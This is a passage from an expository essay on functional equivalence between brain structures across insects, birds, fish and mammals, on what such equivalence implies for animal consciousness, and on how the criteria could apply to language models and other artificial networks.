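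Later work on the circuit explained how the bump moves. When the fly turns, a second set of neurons becomes more active on one side of the brain. Their outputs are shifted round the ring from their inputs, so they excite the neighbouring segment and the bump moves there. Ring neurons, the inhibitory cells that made the ellipsoid body look like a striatum, carry information about landmarks and can keep the bump aligned with them.

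Head-direction cells do a similar job in mammals. Each cell fires most when the animal's head points in one direction, whatever the animal is doing, and both landmarks and the animal's own turns update its signal. These cells are common in parts of the thalamus and in cortex near the hippocampus, not mainly in the basal ganglia. Their combined activity moves through a ring of possible states, although the cells are not physically arranged in a ring. A physical ring is not essential in insects either, since Thoen and colleagues note that the ellipsoid body is a shallow arch in most insects.

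Fiore and colleagues cite the 2015 recordings in support of their account, in which each attractor corresponds to a particular movement response. The recordings fit that account poorly, because when a fly faces north the bump is in the same place whether the fly is walking, grooming or standing still. Competition leaves one winner whether the network encodes heading or selects a movement, so finding an attractor does not show which it does. But a compass needs a continuous series of neighbouring states, whereas a choice between feeding and fleeing needs separate ones.

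A connectome of the fly's central complex, completed in 2021, further supported a role in navigation. It mapped the connections that maintain and update the heading signal, and revealed circuits in the fan-shaped body that could combine heading with the direction of travel or of a goal. The researchers concluded that the wiring suits both flexible navigation and choosing actions according to context, so the connectome did not rule out action selection. By then, Hirth and Fiore had themselves helped model the ellipsoid body's role in spatial navigation, in work included in *The Insect Central Complex*, edited by Heinze and Pfeiffer (2018).

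### When the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Evidence from the central complex | Vertebrate counterpart it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Parallel columns that converge on movement-related outputs, and a ring that updates heading | Basal ganglia in outline, head-direction circuits in detail |
| Lesion effects | Difficulty starting to walk, and circling | Basal ganglia for starting, either for circling |
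| Chemistry | Many GABA neurons and a dopamine supply | Basal ganglia |
| Response properties | Neurons that signal heading | Head-direction circuits |
| Dynamics | One bump of activity that persists and moves round a ring | Head-direction circuits |

Some criteria could fit many more structures than others, so counting the rows would not show whether the two structures are functionally equivalent. GABA and dopamine occur throughout the nervous systems of both insects and vertebrates. A signal that tracks heading in darkness is much rarer, and it indicates the circuit's function more precisely than its transmitters do. The signal may still have evolved separately in the two groups, since any system that must track its heading has to solve the same problem, and artificial networks trained to do this can develop similar rings.

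Ancestry cannot settle whether the central complex is functionally equivalent to the basal ganglia or to the mammalian head-direction system either, because it could have descended from the same circuit as the basal ganglia and still have come to do what head-direction cells do in mammals.

It helps to compare smaller parts and to name the role each time. The fly's compass neurons are a good functional equivalent of mammalian head-direction cells for tracking heading, but the central complex as a whole does more than that. Its ring neurons contribute to choosing between visual cues, remembering places and reacting to repeated air puffs. The accessory lobes help turn the complex's output into movement. The basal ganglia remain a reasonable comparison for starting and sustaining an action, at least at a coarse level.

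Vertebrates may also divide these jobs less neatly than the comparison assumes. In rats, some striatal neurons fire according to the speed of head movement, and some neurons in an output nucleus of the basal ganglia signal the animal's position along one axis. A single insect structure could therefore correspond to parts of several vertebrate structures.

Silencing particular cells can separate the central complex's compass and action-selection roles better than damaging the whole structure. In *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila* (2018), Giraldo and colleagues silenced the compass neurons in flies that were flying under an artificial sun. Normal flies held a steady course at an arbitrary angle to the sun. The silenced flies could still fly and steer, but they headed straight for the light, as expected of an animal without a compass. An equivalent test of the comparison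 with the basal ganglia would silence the neurons thought to select actions and leave the compass intact. If those flies still knew which way they faced but could not start or switch movements, the two roles would belong to different cells within the central complex.

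## From functional equivalence to consciousness

People who compare a crow's NCL with a monkey's PFC often want to know whether the crow is conscious. Here the word means subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Crump and Birch (2022) explain in *Animal Consciousness* that it feels like something to see a colour or to be in pain, and like nothing to be in dreamless sleep. None of the five criteria measures this, so getting from equivalence to consciousness takes a further argument:

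1. A structure or process X is a neural correlate of consciousness in humans.
2. A structure S in another species is the functional equivalent of X.
3. X matters for consciousness because of the role that the criteria capture.
4. Therefore S is evidence that the other species is conscious.

Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on six layers of cells can accept that the NCL is functionally equivalent to the PFC and still reject the conclusion that birds are conscious. Others can reject the argument but still think that birds are conscious. Crump and Birch criticise much of the evidence but are strongly inclined to ascribe consciousness to all mammals and birds.

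### The 2005 criteria

In *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, Seth, Baars and Edelman (2005) use the human brain as a benchmark. When people are conscious, fast, low-amplitude activity spreads widely through the thalamus and cortex and changes with what they are doing. Other mammals show the same activity, which Seth and colleagues take as a sign that consciousness is a major biological adaptation in mammals. They propose more than a dozen further properties of human consciousness to look for in other species, but warn that any homologies would be more remote in animals without a thalamocortical system like ours.

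*Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*, a companion paper by Edelman, Baars and Seth from the same year, considered birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses). It recommended looking for homologous anatomy, physiological signs of conscious states and behaviour consistent with consciousness. It found a strong case for consciousness in birds and left the question open for cephalopods.

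Octopuses have no pallium, so any anatomical case for their consciousness would have to rely on functional equivalents. The evidence that has since strengthened the case for octopus consciousness is mostly behavioural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* describes a 2021 experiment by Robyn Crook in which octopuses chose freely between two chambers. Some then received an injection of acetic acid in an arm and stayed in their preferred chamber while it took effect. They avoided that chamber afterwards. This is evidence of pain that doesn't depend on matching any part of the octopus brain with a part of ours.

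### Which part of the human brain

To find neural correlates of consciousness, researchers compare people who are awake with people under anaesthesia, or trials in which someone sees a faint picture with trials in which they miss it. They usually learn what a person saw by asking. But someone who sees the picture also remembers it, thinks about it and prepares an answer, so a difference in brain activity might come from any of these.

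According to Crump and Birch, this problem underlies a long dispute over where consciousness arises. One camp favours a network of frontal and parietal areas that includes the PFC. It tends to hold global workspace theory, in which people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. The other camp favours a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex and attributes the frontal activity to reporting and reflecting on an experience. It tends to prefer recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback signals within the sensory pathways, or integrated information theory, which ties it to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another.

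Frässle and colleagues tried to separate experience from report by showing a different picture to each eye, which makes people see the two pictures alternate. Eye movements and pupil size tracked the alternations, so the researchers could follow what a person was seeing without asking. Frontal activity differed between trials with and without a report, and the researchers interpreted this difference as a correlate of reporting.

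That favours the back of the brain, but Crump and Birch point out that eye movements might track processing that comes before experience, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without being part of it. A defender of the global workspace theory could say that the eyes follow the picture the brain is about to broadcast, and that the person sees it only after the broadcast.

If the frontal camp is right, the NCL is the obvious bird structure to study. If the other camp is right, the relevant structures are probably sensory areas such as the entopallium and the hyperpallium. Researchers have compared these areas with neocortex, but most of the experiments that support functional equivalence involve the NCL. A discovery about humans could therefore make much of that work irrelevant to consciousness, even though the NCL would still be as good an equivalent of the PFC.

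The best-supported match between the NCL and the PFC is in working memory, which Crump and Birch list among the processes that may draw on conscious experience without being part of its basis. In that case, a bird's working memory would be evidence of consciousness only if the bird could not do the same thing unconsciously.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün avoid choosing between the camps by checking birds against all three theories:

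| Theory | What birds have | What researchers have yet to show |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Highly connected hubs, including the NCL, and NCL activity that follows a crow's report | How activity in the rest of the network differs between seen and unseen stimuli |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback connections in the visual pathway and the NCL | That interrupting the feedback changes what a bird perceives |
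| Integrated information | Layers and columns in the sensory pallium | A grid of specialised cell groups like one in the mouse cortex, or a complex response to a magnetic pulse that fades in deep sleep |

They conclude that birds mostly meet the requirements of the first two theories, that nobody has shown this for the third, and that the findings don't yet allow a strong conclusion. Drießen (2025) was much less cautious in a press release from their university, writing that birds "demonstrate" that conscious processing is possible without a cerebral cortex. The paper claims only that if birds are conscious, and if their consciousness arises partly in the NCL, then consciousness doesn't need a layered structure.

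The entry for global workspace theory is also weaker than it looks. Güntürkün and colleagues note that many species, whatever their cognitive abilities, have brains with specialised modules, hubs and short paths between regions, because such networks communicate efficiently. If such a network is enough to meet the theory's anatomical requirement, many animals meet it.

### How the criteria combine

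If researchers settle on the PFC, they then have to decide how strong the five kinds of evidence are together, which depends on whether they are independent. Overlap can greatly weaken a case that looks overwhelming. In an invented example, a bird area is four times as likely to meet any one criterion if it is equivalent to the PFC as it is if it isn't, so meeting one criterion multiplies the odds of equivalence by 4. If all five criteria were independent, meeting them all would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and turn odds of 1 to 10 into about 100 to 1. If they overlapped so much that they amounted to only two independent tests, meeting them all would multiply the odds by 16 and raise them to only 1.6 to 1.

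The criteria overlap. For example, anatomists locate the NCL partly by its dopamine, and dopamine makes delay activity there less surprising.

The same is true of the four features that Güntürkün and colleagues call hard to replace: a large number of neurons in the associative areas of the pallium, an area like the PFC, a dense dopamine supply to associative areas, and working memory that relies on changing patterns of activity. In monkeys, for example, short bursts of fast "gamma" waves accompany the encoding of new items, and bursts of slower "beta" waves suppress the gamma bursts. Güntürkün and colleagues report strong evidence of similar dynamics in the NCL of crows. But three of the four features describe this single region, since its dopamine supply is part of the reason for calling it PFC-like and the bursts were recorded inside it.

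The number of neurons is more independent, but the match is rough. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a chimpanzee about 7.4 billion. The crow's associative neurons and the chimpanzee's prefrontal neurons are closer in number, but Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

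The four features were proposed as a speculative account of complex cognition, such as planning and reasoning about causes, not as requirements for consciousness. A pigeon learns new tasks more slowly than a crow and generalises less well, but this is little evidence of whether it feels pain. Using the four features as signs of consciousness would require a separate argument that only clever animals are conscious.

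Researchers also need to decide whether an area must meet every criterion. If it must, the NCL fails, since its main thalamic input in pigeons doesn't match the PFC's and it lacks the PFC's layers. If meeting one criterion is enough, too many areas qualify, including the hyperpallium, because damage to it impairs reversal learning. In practice, researchers look for a good overall match, which leaves them to judge how much each mismatch matters.

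Researchers risk judging mismatches after the fact. Güntürkün and colleagues report that birds lack several of the sleep rhythms that help mammals store memories, including sharp-wave ripples in the hippocampus, and suggest that birds evolved another way to store them. They may well be right, but if a shared feature counts as hard to replace and a missing one counts as replaced by evolution, any mixture of matches and mismatches would fit a claim of equivalence. Stating the structure's role beforehand partly solves this problem, because a missing feature then matters only if the role depends on it. If the role is remembering a colour for three seconds, for example, hippocampal ripples are probably unimportant.

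One difference can also make up for another. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, give the example of the nerve fibres that squid and fish use to escape from predators. The speed V of a nerve impulse follows the relation

V ∝ (1/Cₘ) × √(d / (4RₘRᵢ))

where d is the fibre's diameter, Cₘ and Rₘ are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and Rᵢ is the resistance of the fluid inside. Squid have enormous fibres, 1 to 1.5 mm across. The corresponding fish fibres are only 0.04 to 0.09 mm across, but they have a coat of myelin, a fatty insulator that alters Cₘ and Rₘ. Someone who compared diameters alone would conclude that the fish fibre could not do the squid fibre's job.

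Physiologists can dismiss the difference in diameter because they have an equation for speed, but nobody has an equation for consciousness. If the NCL has more of one receptor than the PFC and less of another, no one can say whether the two differences cancel out, or whether either affects experience at all. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, calls the general difficulty the "measurement problem". Evolutionary explanations of consciousness need comparative data, but researchers have to gather the data without an agreed theory of what they are measuring.

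### One mind, several kinds of brain

The argument also assumes that a different physical structure can support consciousness if it plays the right role. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and in the 1960s it became the standard objection to the identity theory, which says that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If an octopus can be in pain without any of the brain states that accompany pain in humans, pain can't be identical to one of those states.

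Polger and Shapiro, in *Bird Brains*, do not consider birds a good example of multiple realization, even though birds lack a neocortex and still do much of what mammals do. They accept a case only if the two systems belong to the same kind in one scientific classification and to different kinds in another. The physical differences must also contribute to what the systems have in common, and must go beyond ordinary variation within a kind. Two corkscrews of different colours do not qualify, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks, but a corkscrew and a pump that forces the cork out with air do.

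Polger and Shapiro then compare hearing in the mammalian neocortex and the bird DVR. Following Karten, they argue that the neurons have very similar shapes and nearly identical connections. The neurons form layers in mammals and clusters in birds, but Polger and Shapiro consider this difference as irrelevant as the colour of a corkscrew. On their view, birds and mammals hear by the same neural mechanism, so this is not a case of multiple realization.

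Mallatt and Feinberg reply that the shared circuit consists of only three neurons, one for input, one for connections within the pallium and one for output. Lampreys have it too, but lack the higher abilities of birds and mammals. The bird and mammal circuits also differ in detail. In birds, the intermediate neurons send more feedback to the input neurons, and the input neurons of the DVR project straight to the striatum. Mallatt and Feinberg conclude that birds and mammals have the same mental abilities through different mechanisms.

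The reply is convincing about the three-neuron circuit but less so elsewhere. Birds and mammals both have sensory maps, columns and long sideways fibres, and Mallatt and Feinberg discount these similarities because they evolved separately. But two mechanisms can be of the same kind even if they have different origins, just as two inventors can independently build the same corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro also mention Karten's claim of homology as a further conjecture, and their comparison could hold without it. Later evidence that most excitatory cell types have diverged is a bigger problem for the comparison, which relies on the cells being alike.

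If Polger and Shapiro are right, bird consciousness becomes easier to argue for, because even an identity theorist could accept that the same neural mechanism produces the same experience in a bird. But their example is hearing, which takes place in the part of the bird pallium that most resembles neocortex. The NCL has no layers or columns, and Güntürkün and colleagues say that researchers know little about its internal circuits. Both sides would need to understand those circuits to extend their arguments to the NCL.

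Both sides also start by granting that birds and mammals have the same mental abilities. Polger and Shapiro call this concession provisional and controversial. The concession is reasonable for hearing, which experimenters can test, but for consciousness it would assume what the argument is meant to establish. Mallatt and Feinberg defend it by arguing that competing animals needed the same psychological states to survive. But selection acts on what animals do, so an unconscious process that produced equally good behaviour would survive just as well.

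### How closely the roles must match

Mallatt and Feinberg believe that consciousness can arise in several kinds of brain, but not many. Shapiro made a similar proposal about mental states in 2004, using cork removal as an analogy. There are few ways to remove a cork besides pulling, pushing, sucking or twisting it out. If consciousness also has few possible mechanisms, a structure with the right role probably has a mechanism like ours, which would make functional equivalence much better evidence of consciousness.

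Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. All three groups share features such as elaborate sense organs, large memory regions and neurons arranged in maps of the outside world, and Feinberg and Mallatt take this as evidence that evolution had few options. But they had counted an animal as conscious only if its brain built detailed, mapped representations of the world and it could learn in complex ways from reward and punishment. Animals chosen this way would be expected to have maps and good memories. Some of the other shared features, such as synchronised brain waves, are not part of the selection rule and so are better support for the claim.

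How close the match must be depends on how one describes the role. If the role is to collect information from several sources and broadcast the result, four light sensors could fill it when wired to a fifth unit that signals the brightest reading back to all of them. Hardly anyone thinks such a device is conscious. A much narrower description, which requires input from the thalamus to layer 4 of a six-layered sheet, excludes every animal except mammals. Requiring the parts of the PFC that are especially enlarged in primates would exclude most mammals as well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a small minority of current theories require those parts.

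Even for vision, whether two brain structures count as functionally equivalent can depend on how finely their function is described. Researchers rerouted the visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals responded to light as something they saw. At that level of description, auditory cortex had taken over the role of visual cortex. But the ferrets were worse than normal at telling visual stimuli apart, so Polger and Shapiro deny that they had the same kind of vision, and Mallatt and Feinberg agree. Researchers can measure this deficit and decide whether it matters, but they have no such test of whether the NCL's version of a role falls short of what experience requires.

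### Key's argument about fish

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a 2015 paper by Key, a prominent sceptic about fish pain, claims that fish cannot feel pain or fear because they lack a cerebral cortex or a homologue of one. Theories that give the cortex a crucial role in consciousness, especially higher-order theories (which require the brain to represent its own states), give his claim some support.

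Key's inference requires the cortex to be necessary for consciousness in every animal, which is a stronger claim than the argument from functional equivalence needs. Experiments on humans can show at most that the cortex is necessary in humans. The same reasoning about memory would wrongly imply that octopuses cannot form lasting memories because they have no hippocampus, but they form them with the help of the vertical lobe.

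The level of homology also has to be specified. Fish have a pallium homologous to the mammalian pallium, so Key must mean something more specific, such as homology to the neocortex. Birds pass that test because of their hyperpallium. The NCL would not count, even though it is the region with the best evidence of a role like the PFC's.

Some who argue that fish feel pain, such as Björn Merker, reply that consciousness depends on midbrain structures that all vertebrates have. Others accept that the cortex is central in humans but expect other animals to have equivalents. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of global workspace theory, has written that he would not be surprised to find that many birds and fish had independently evolved a similar workspace.

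The third reply relies on behaviour. Injured trout, goldfish and zebrafish move protectively and rub the affected area, and anaesthetics reduce these behaviours. Pike hooked once have avoided artificial lures for up to a year. Sceptics remain unconvinced, and no single study is decisive. The encyclopedia also describes a middle position, that the evidence makes consciousness in fish a realistic possibility and that this is enough to justify caution in how people treat them.

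Key's case would be stronger if researchers had searched the fish brain thoroughly and found nothing that played the role of the cortex, but there is at least one candidate. Maldarelli and Güntürkün cite a proposal by Zacks and colleagues, based on the anatomy of jawed fishes, that the counterpart of the hippocampus served as the global workspace in early vertebrates and that other structures later took over that role in mammals and birds.

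### Linked models

A 2026 conference proposal, *Integrating mammalian and non-mammalian consciousness research*, tries to reconcile the evidence that the cortex is crucial for consciousness in mammals with the evidence that animals without a cortex are conscious. It rejects relying on a single abstract description of the role because of the "small network" problem, which the light sensors illustrate. It also rejects treating each group of animals entirely separately, since we could then learn nothing about fish from findings about mammals.

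The proposal recommends using a metamodel, which describes in general terms what a conscious brain must do, and an instantiation model, which describes the neurons and connections that do it in one group of animals. For the metamodel it suggests unlimited associative learning, a theory by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that links consciousness to open-ended learning. This kind of learning requires systems for perception, value, memory and movement, and a central hub that connects them. Global workspace theory would be the instantiation model for mammals. Researchers would use the metamodel to decide what to look for in a new species, then revise it if some of its features turned out to be unique to mammals.

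The proposal describes well how work on the NCL could proceed. Researchers could build a model of the bird brain with the NCL as a candidate hub, specify its inputs and outputs, and then drop any reference to cortical layers from the metamodel. But dropping the layers is justified only if birds are conscious. Similarly, if a fish had no central hub, theorists could remove the hub from the metamodel or conclude that the fish was not conscious. The proposal relies on explanatory power, predictive success and unification to guide such revisions. These could favour either choice, so researchers also need evidence of consciousness that doesn't come from the models.

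### What behaviour has to supply

Crump and Birch conclude that there is no "neural shortcut" to evidence of consciousness. Their main example is the crow experiment in which NCL activity followed the birds' reports of a faint stimulus. Treating this activity as evidence of consciousness assumes that the crows' head movements were reports of experience. The two birds had 26,000 and 41,000 training trials, and stimuli that people don't consciously see can trigger simple trained responses, including holding back a movement, so the crows might also have processed the stimulus unconsciously. However, the birds had to wait 2.5 seconds before they learned which response to make, and the human studies that Crump and Birch cite found this kind of learning across a delay only with stimuli that people consciously saw.

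More flexible reports would be stronger evidence of consciousness. In one experiment, bumblebees that could see two shapes but not touch them learned which one came with a reward. In the dark, they spent more time on the rewarded shape, which they could identify only by touch. Crump and Birch suggest training animals to report a stimulus in one sense and testing them in another, because combining information across the senses is linked to conscious perception in humans. If crows could do this, the behaviour would provide most of the evidence for consciousness. Recordings from the NCL would then help to show how the crow brain produces it.

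Behavioural evidence of consciousness can also depend on similar brains. Ben-Haim and colleagues gave 4 macaques and 145 people a task in which a cue appeared on the opposite side of a screen from an upcoming target. A 250-millisecond cue helped both species find the target faster, while a 17- or 33-millisecond cue slowed them down. The people said they had not seen the brief cues. The longer cues were also stronger signals, which might explain the difference without appealing to consciousness. To rule this out, the team told some people about the brief cues partway through. Many of them then began to notice the cues and did almost as well as with the long ones, although the signal was no stronger.

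Nobody can give a macaque the same instruction. The conclusion carries over to macaques only if their brains work like human brains, which is plausible for two primates. For a crow, functional equivalence could provide some of that similarity. This use of functional equivalence is more modest than the argument from neural correlates, because the experiment provides the evidence of consciousness and the equivalence only helps justify applying the human control to birds.

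A second approach doesn't rely on the analogy. Researchers could lengthen a stimulus gradually until performance suddenly changed, say at 50 milliseconds, and then test whether the change came at the same point in several unrelated tasks that people seem to do better when they consciously see the stimulus. The more tasks that changed at the same point, the less likely it would be that signal strength alone explained the result. The method could work for bees and octopuses, but it is laborious and probably wouldn't suit snails or earthworms, whose abilities may be too limited.

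Even a clear behavioural result could conflict with the neural evidence. Crump and Birch imagine an animal that shows the same threshold across many tasks but, unlike humans, processes the stimuli above it without any feedback between brain areas. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could say that the animal has two kinds of unconscious processing. Someone who trusted the behaviour could say that the animal is conscious and that consciousness does not require feedback. Finding more functional equivalents in the animal's brain would not settle this, because the two sides would disagree about whether feedback is part of the role an equivalent must match.

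## Which criteria can be checked in an artificial network

Functional equivalence doesn't depend on ancestry, so part of an artificial network could in principle be the functional equivalent of a brain area. Researchers can study a network much more thoroughly than a brain because they can read every connection, repeat an input exactly and restore any part they remove. *Representation with a capital 'R'* proposes treating neural networks as a new species of model organism. But the five criteria come from comparisons between animals, which share transmitters, many genes and, among vertebrates, some anatomy. A network has none of these, so each criterion needs a stand-in for the biological feature it relies on, and a badly chosen stand-in can produce a false match.

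### Connections without landmarks

Most of the recent work concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Current ones use a design called the transformer. The model splits its text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers and acts as a shared memory, because each layer reads it and adds its result. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of simple units does further computation at each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

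Anyone with access to the model can read every weight, so tracers are unnecessary. Interpreting the weights is harder, because a transformer has no fixed points except its input and output, and none of the inherited landmarks that anatomists use to match connections between species.

A wiring diagram like the pigeon's would show very little about a transformer. The layers share a memory, so each one connects directly to every later one. A model with 32 layers therefore has 496 of the 992 possible ordered connections, or 50%, compared with 13% in the pigeon. Betweenness centrality, the measure that identified the NCL as a hub, would be zero for every layer because no shortest path between two layers passes through a third. A transformer could still have a hub, but finding it would require measuring the sizes of the weights.

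Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a hub in Claude, a language model made by their company, Anthropic. They studied patterns in the shared vector that make the model more likely to produce particular words. Through the middle layers, the next block of units amplified these patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads also copied them between positions with unusual accuracy. These patterns are a reasonable stand-in for a hub, because many parts of the network seem to use the same format. But the team had chosen them for their influence on the model's output, so it is less surprising that later layers amplify them.

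Models built from a real connectome avoid the landmark problem, because each unit represents a known neuron or cell type. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a network that copies the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The researchers trained the network to detect motion to set the neuron and synapse properties missing from the connectome. Its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons based only on the fly's wiring and the neurons' predicted transmitters. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones flies need to start feeding.

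These results show that detailed wiring can predict a lot about activity, at least in fairly direct pathways from the senses to movement. They don't help match a transformer with a brain, because researchers took the fly models' correspondences from the fly itself. In a transformer, they have to discover the correspondence, usually by studying what the parts do.

### Ablation in place of lesions

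To ablate part of a network, researchers set the activity of chosen units to zero or another value and let the rest run as usual. Unlike a lesion, this doesn't cut passing fibres or spread into neighbouring tissue. The same model can also process the same sentence with and without those units.

Neuroscientists find the human language network by scanning people as they read sentences and lists of non-words, then selecting the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units each, they compared all 131,072 units and defined the language network as the 1% whose responses most strongly favored sentences over non-words.

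They then ablated these units in ten models and, as a control, ablated the same number of randomly chosen units, repeating the control three times. Most of the models could still complete "The quick brown fox" correctly after losing the random units, but they produced nonsense after losing the language units. Removing only the top 0.125% of language units caused a large drop in performance on three sets of language tests (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations), while removing random units had little effect (0.1).

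The result only partly matches the effects of lesions in people. People with damage confined to the language network lose language but can still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a language model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails every task. They looked for separate units for demanding reasoning and for social reasoning, and found the first in only three of the ten models and the second in only four. The team used only one test for each ability, and the models had no more than 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so larger models might show a clearer division.

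Outlier units, which have unusually large activity, might also explain the large drop in language ability. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the method may have selected these units. Setting them to zero could disrupt everything after them, whether or not they are involved in language. A random control wouldn't expose this problem because it would probably miss most of the outliers. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a control group of the least active units, but these are even less like the outliers. A better test would ablate equally active units that don't prefer sentences, or replace each unit's activity with its average instead of zero.

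*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 units, about 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for random units. This is strong evidence that the model's choice of word depends on these units, but the comparison with random units gives little evidence about whether they serve grammar in particular.

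A double dissociation is a stricter test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for one between Chinese and English in 17 models. The researchers identified the units most important for each language, ablated them, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 44 sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units reliably hurt English more in only five. The result also depended on how the researchers measured a unit's importance, and exact ablation doesn't help much if the choice of units is arbitrary.

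An ablation can also miss a real contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. A pigeon that recovers from an NCL lesion needs hundreds of trials, but a transformer can compensate immediately, without learning, because its later layers receive a different input and respond differently. Researchers can test for compensation by holding the later layers at the values they had in the intact run, which nobody can do in a pigeon.

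As with the simulated microprocessor, even a clean ablation result shows which units the output needs but not what they compute.

### Stand-ins for neuromodulators

A network has no molecules, so researchers can only look for something that does a neuromodulator's job. In the PFC and probably the NCL, dopamine helps active neurons to keep firing, has little effect on quiet ones, and works best at a middle concentration. A single number can imitate all of this. Suppose a unit's activity x at each step is its previous activity multiplied by a gain g:

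x(t + 1) = g × x(t)

If the activity starts at 1 and the gain is 0.5, the activity falls to 0.125 after three steps, so the unit soon loses the memory. If the gain is 1, the activity stays at 1. If the gain is 1.5, the activity grows to about 3.4 after three steps and will eventually overwhelm other signals. A unit that starts at 0 stays at 0, whatever the gain.

This match is weak evidence because almost any feedback that depends on multiplication would produce it, and a network designer can add such feedback in one line of code.

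A reward-error signal is another candidate. Many learning algorithms calculate

δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the network expected before it, V′ is the future reward it expects now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a network expected 0.4, receives 1 and expects nothing more, the error is 0.6, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful action more likely. Neuroscientists often compare this signal with the bursts of midbrain dopamine neurons. But the case for the NCL relies mainly on dopamine's effect on memory during a delay, and a teaching signal would be the counterpart of a different role. A language model also usually receives such signals only during training, so nothing corresponds to them when someone is using it.

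These stand-ins keep only the part of the criterion about how an area responds to a neuromodulator. That part concerns response properties and dynamics, so counting it again under chemistry would overstate the case for equivalence.

Requiring real molecules would avoid this, but then no artificial network could ever pass. That requirement would make sense for someone who believes that consciousness depends on its biological material. It would not suit a claim about a structure's role, because it would rule out the network before anyone had studied its role.

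Besides tuning memory circuits, brain chemistry also helps keep animals awake and alert. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that Claude has none of the molecular and brainstem mechanisms that do this, and they therefore doubt that ablating part of it could produce anything like sleep or coma. No single gain setting in a language model is known to have a comparable function.

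### Responses that the task produces

Recording from an artificial network avoids electrodes' bias towards large, active neurons. The main difficulty, as with trained crows, is that the task itself may produce the similar response.

Heading is a good test because scientists know the biological circuit well. Cueva and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system by optimization of recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track heading from turning speed. A recurrent network can hold a memory because its activity at each step depends on its activity at the step before. After training, some units each preferred one heading, like the fly's compass neurons. Others behaved like the neurons that shift the bump of activity when the fly turns. The connections between the two kinds of unit also resembled those in the animal circuit.

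The ring of preferred headings is weak evidence on its own, since heading is circular and the network had to represent it somehow. The shifter units and their connections are stronger evidence because the researchers did not build them in. The network is a good functional equivalent of the fly's compass for one role, tracking heading.

Earlier studies had reported that networks that track position develop units like grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, found that this depended heavily on particular design choices, and that many networks learned the task without developing such units. If researchers adjust a network until it resembles the brain, the resemblance is partly a result of their choices.

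The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found pass a better test, which used different stimuli from those used to select the units. Like the human language network, the units responded most strongly to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, and more strongly to natural language than to equations and computer code. Random units had a different response profile.

### Dynamics in discrete steps

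A brain runs continuously, while most artificial networks run in steps, so some kinds of dynamics are hard to compare and others have no counterpart.

A transformer has two sequences that could stand in for time. Its vector changes from layer to layer as it processes one position, and from token to token as it reads and writes. Neither kind of step has a fixed duration. A pattern that repeats every ten tokens might take a second on a slow computer and a tenth of a second on a fast one, so matching it to a slow wave of one cycle per second would be meaningless. Researchers can still compare the order of events, how many steps a state lasts, or whether a change is gradual or sudden.

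A transformer also has no activity between requests. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that it can't reproduce the spontaneous resting activity that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt in animals. But they add that successive layers can partly substitute for a recurrent loop, and that a model that takes its own output as input while generating text does have a loop, although each pass through it must go through a token.

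Recurrent networks are easier to compare with brains. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow et al., 2023) introduces Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares the rules by which two systems change, whereas representational similarity analysis compares the patterns they pass through. DSA describes each system's recent history as a list of numbers, then finds the matrix of weights, A, that best predicts the next list from the current one. It compares the two matrices after allowing for a rotation of the coordinates, since different networks use different units for the same job.

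Suppose two systems each have four possible states, at the top, right, bottom and left of a circle. System 1 moves a quarter turn at every step, like a clock. System 2 stays wherever it starts, like a memory. The distances between the four states are the same in both, so RSA would give a perfect score. But the rules differ:

A₁ = [0 −1; 1 0] and A₂ = [1 0; 0 1]

No rotation of the coordinates can turn one into the other. The distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences, is always 2.

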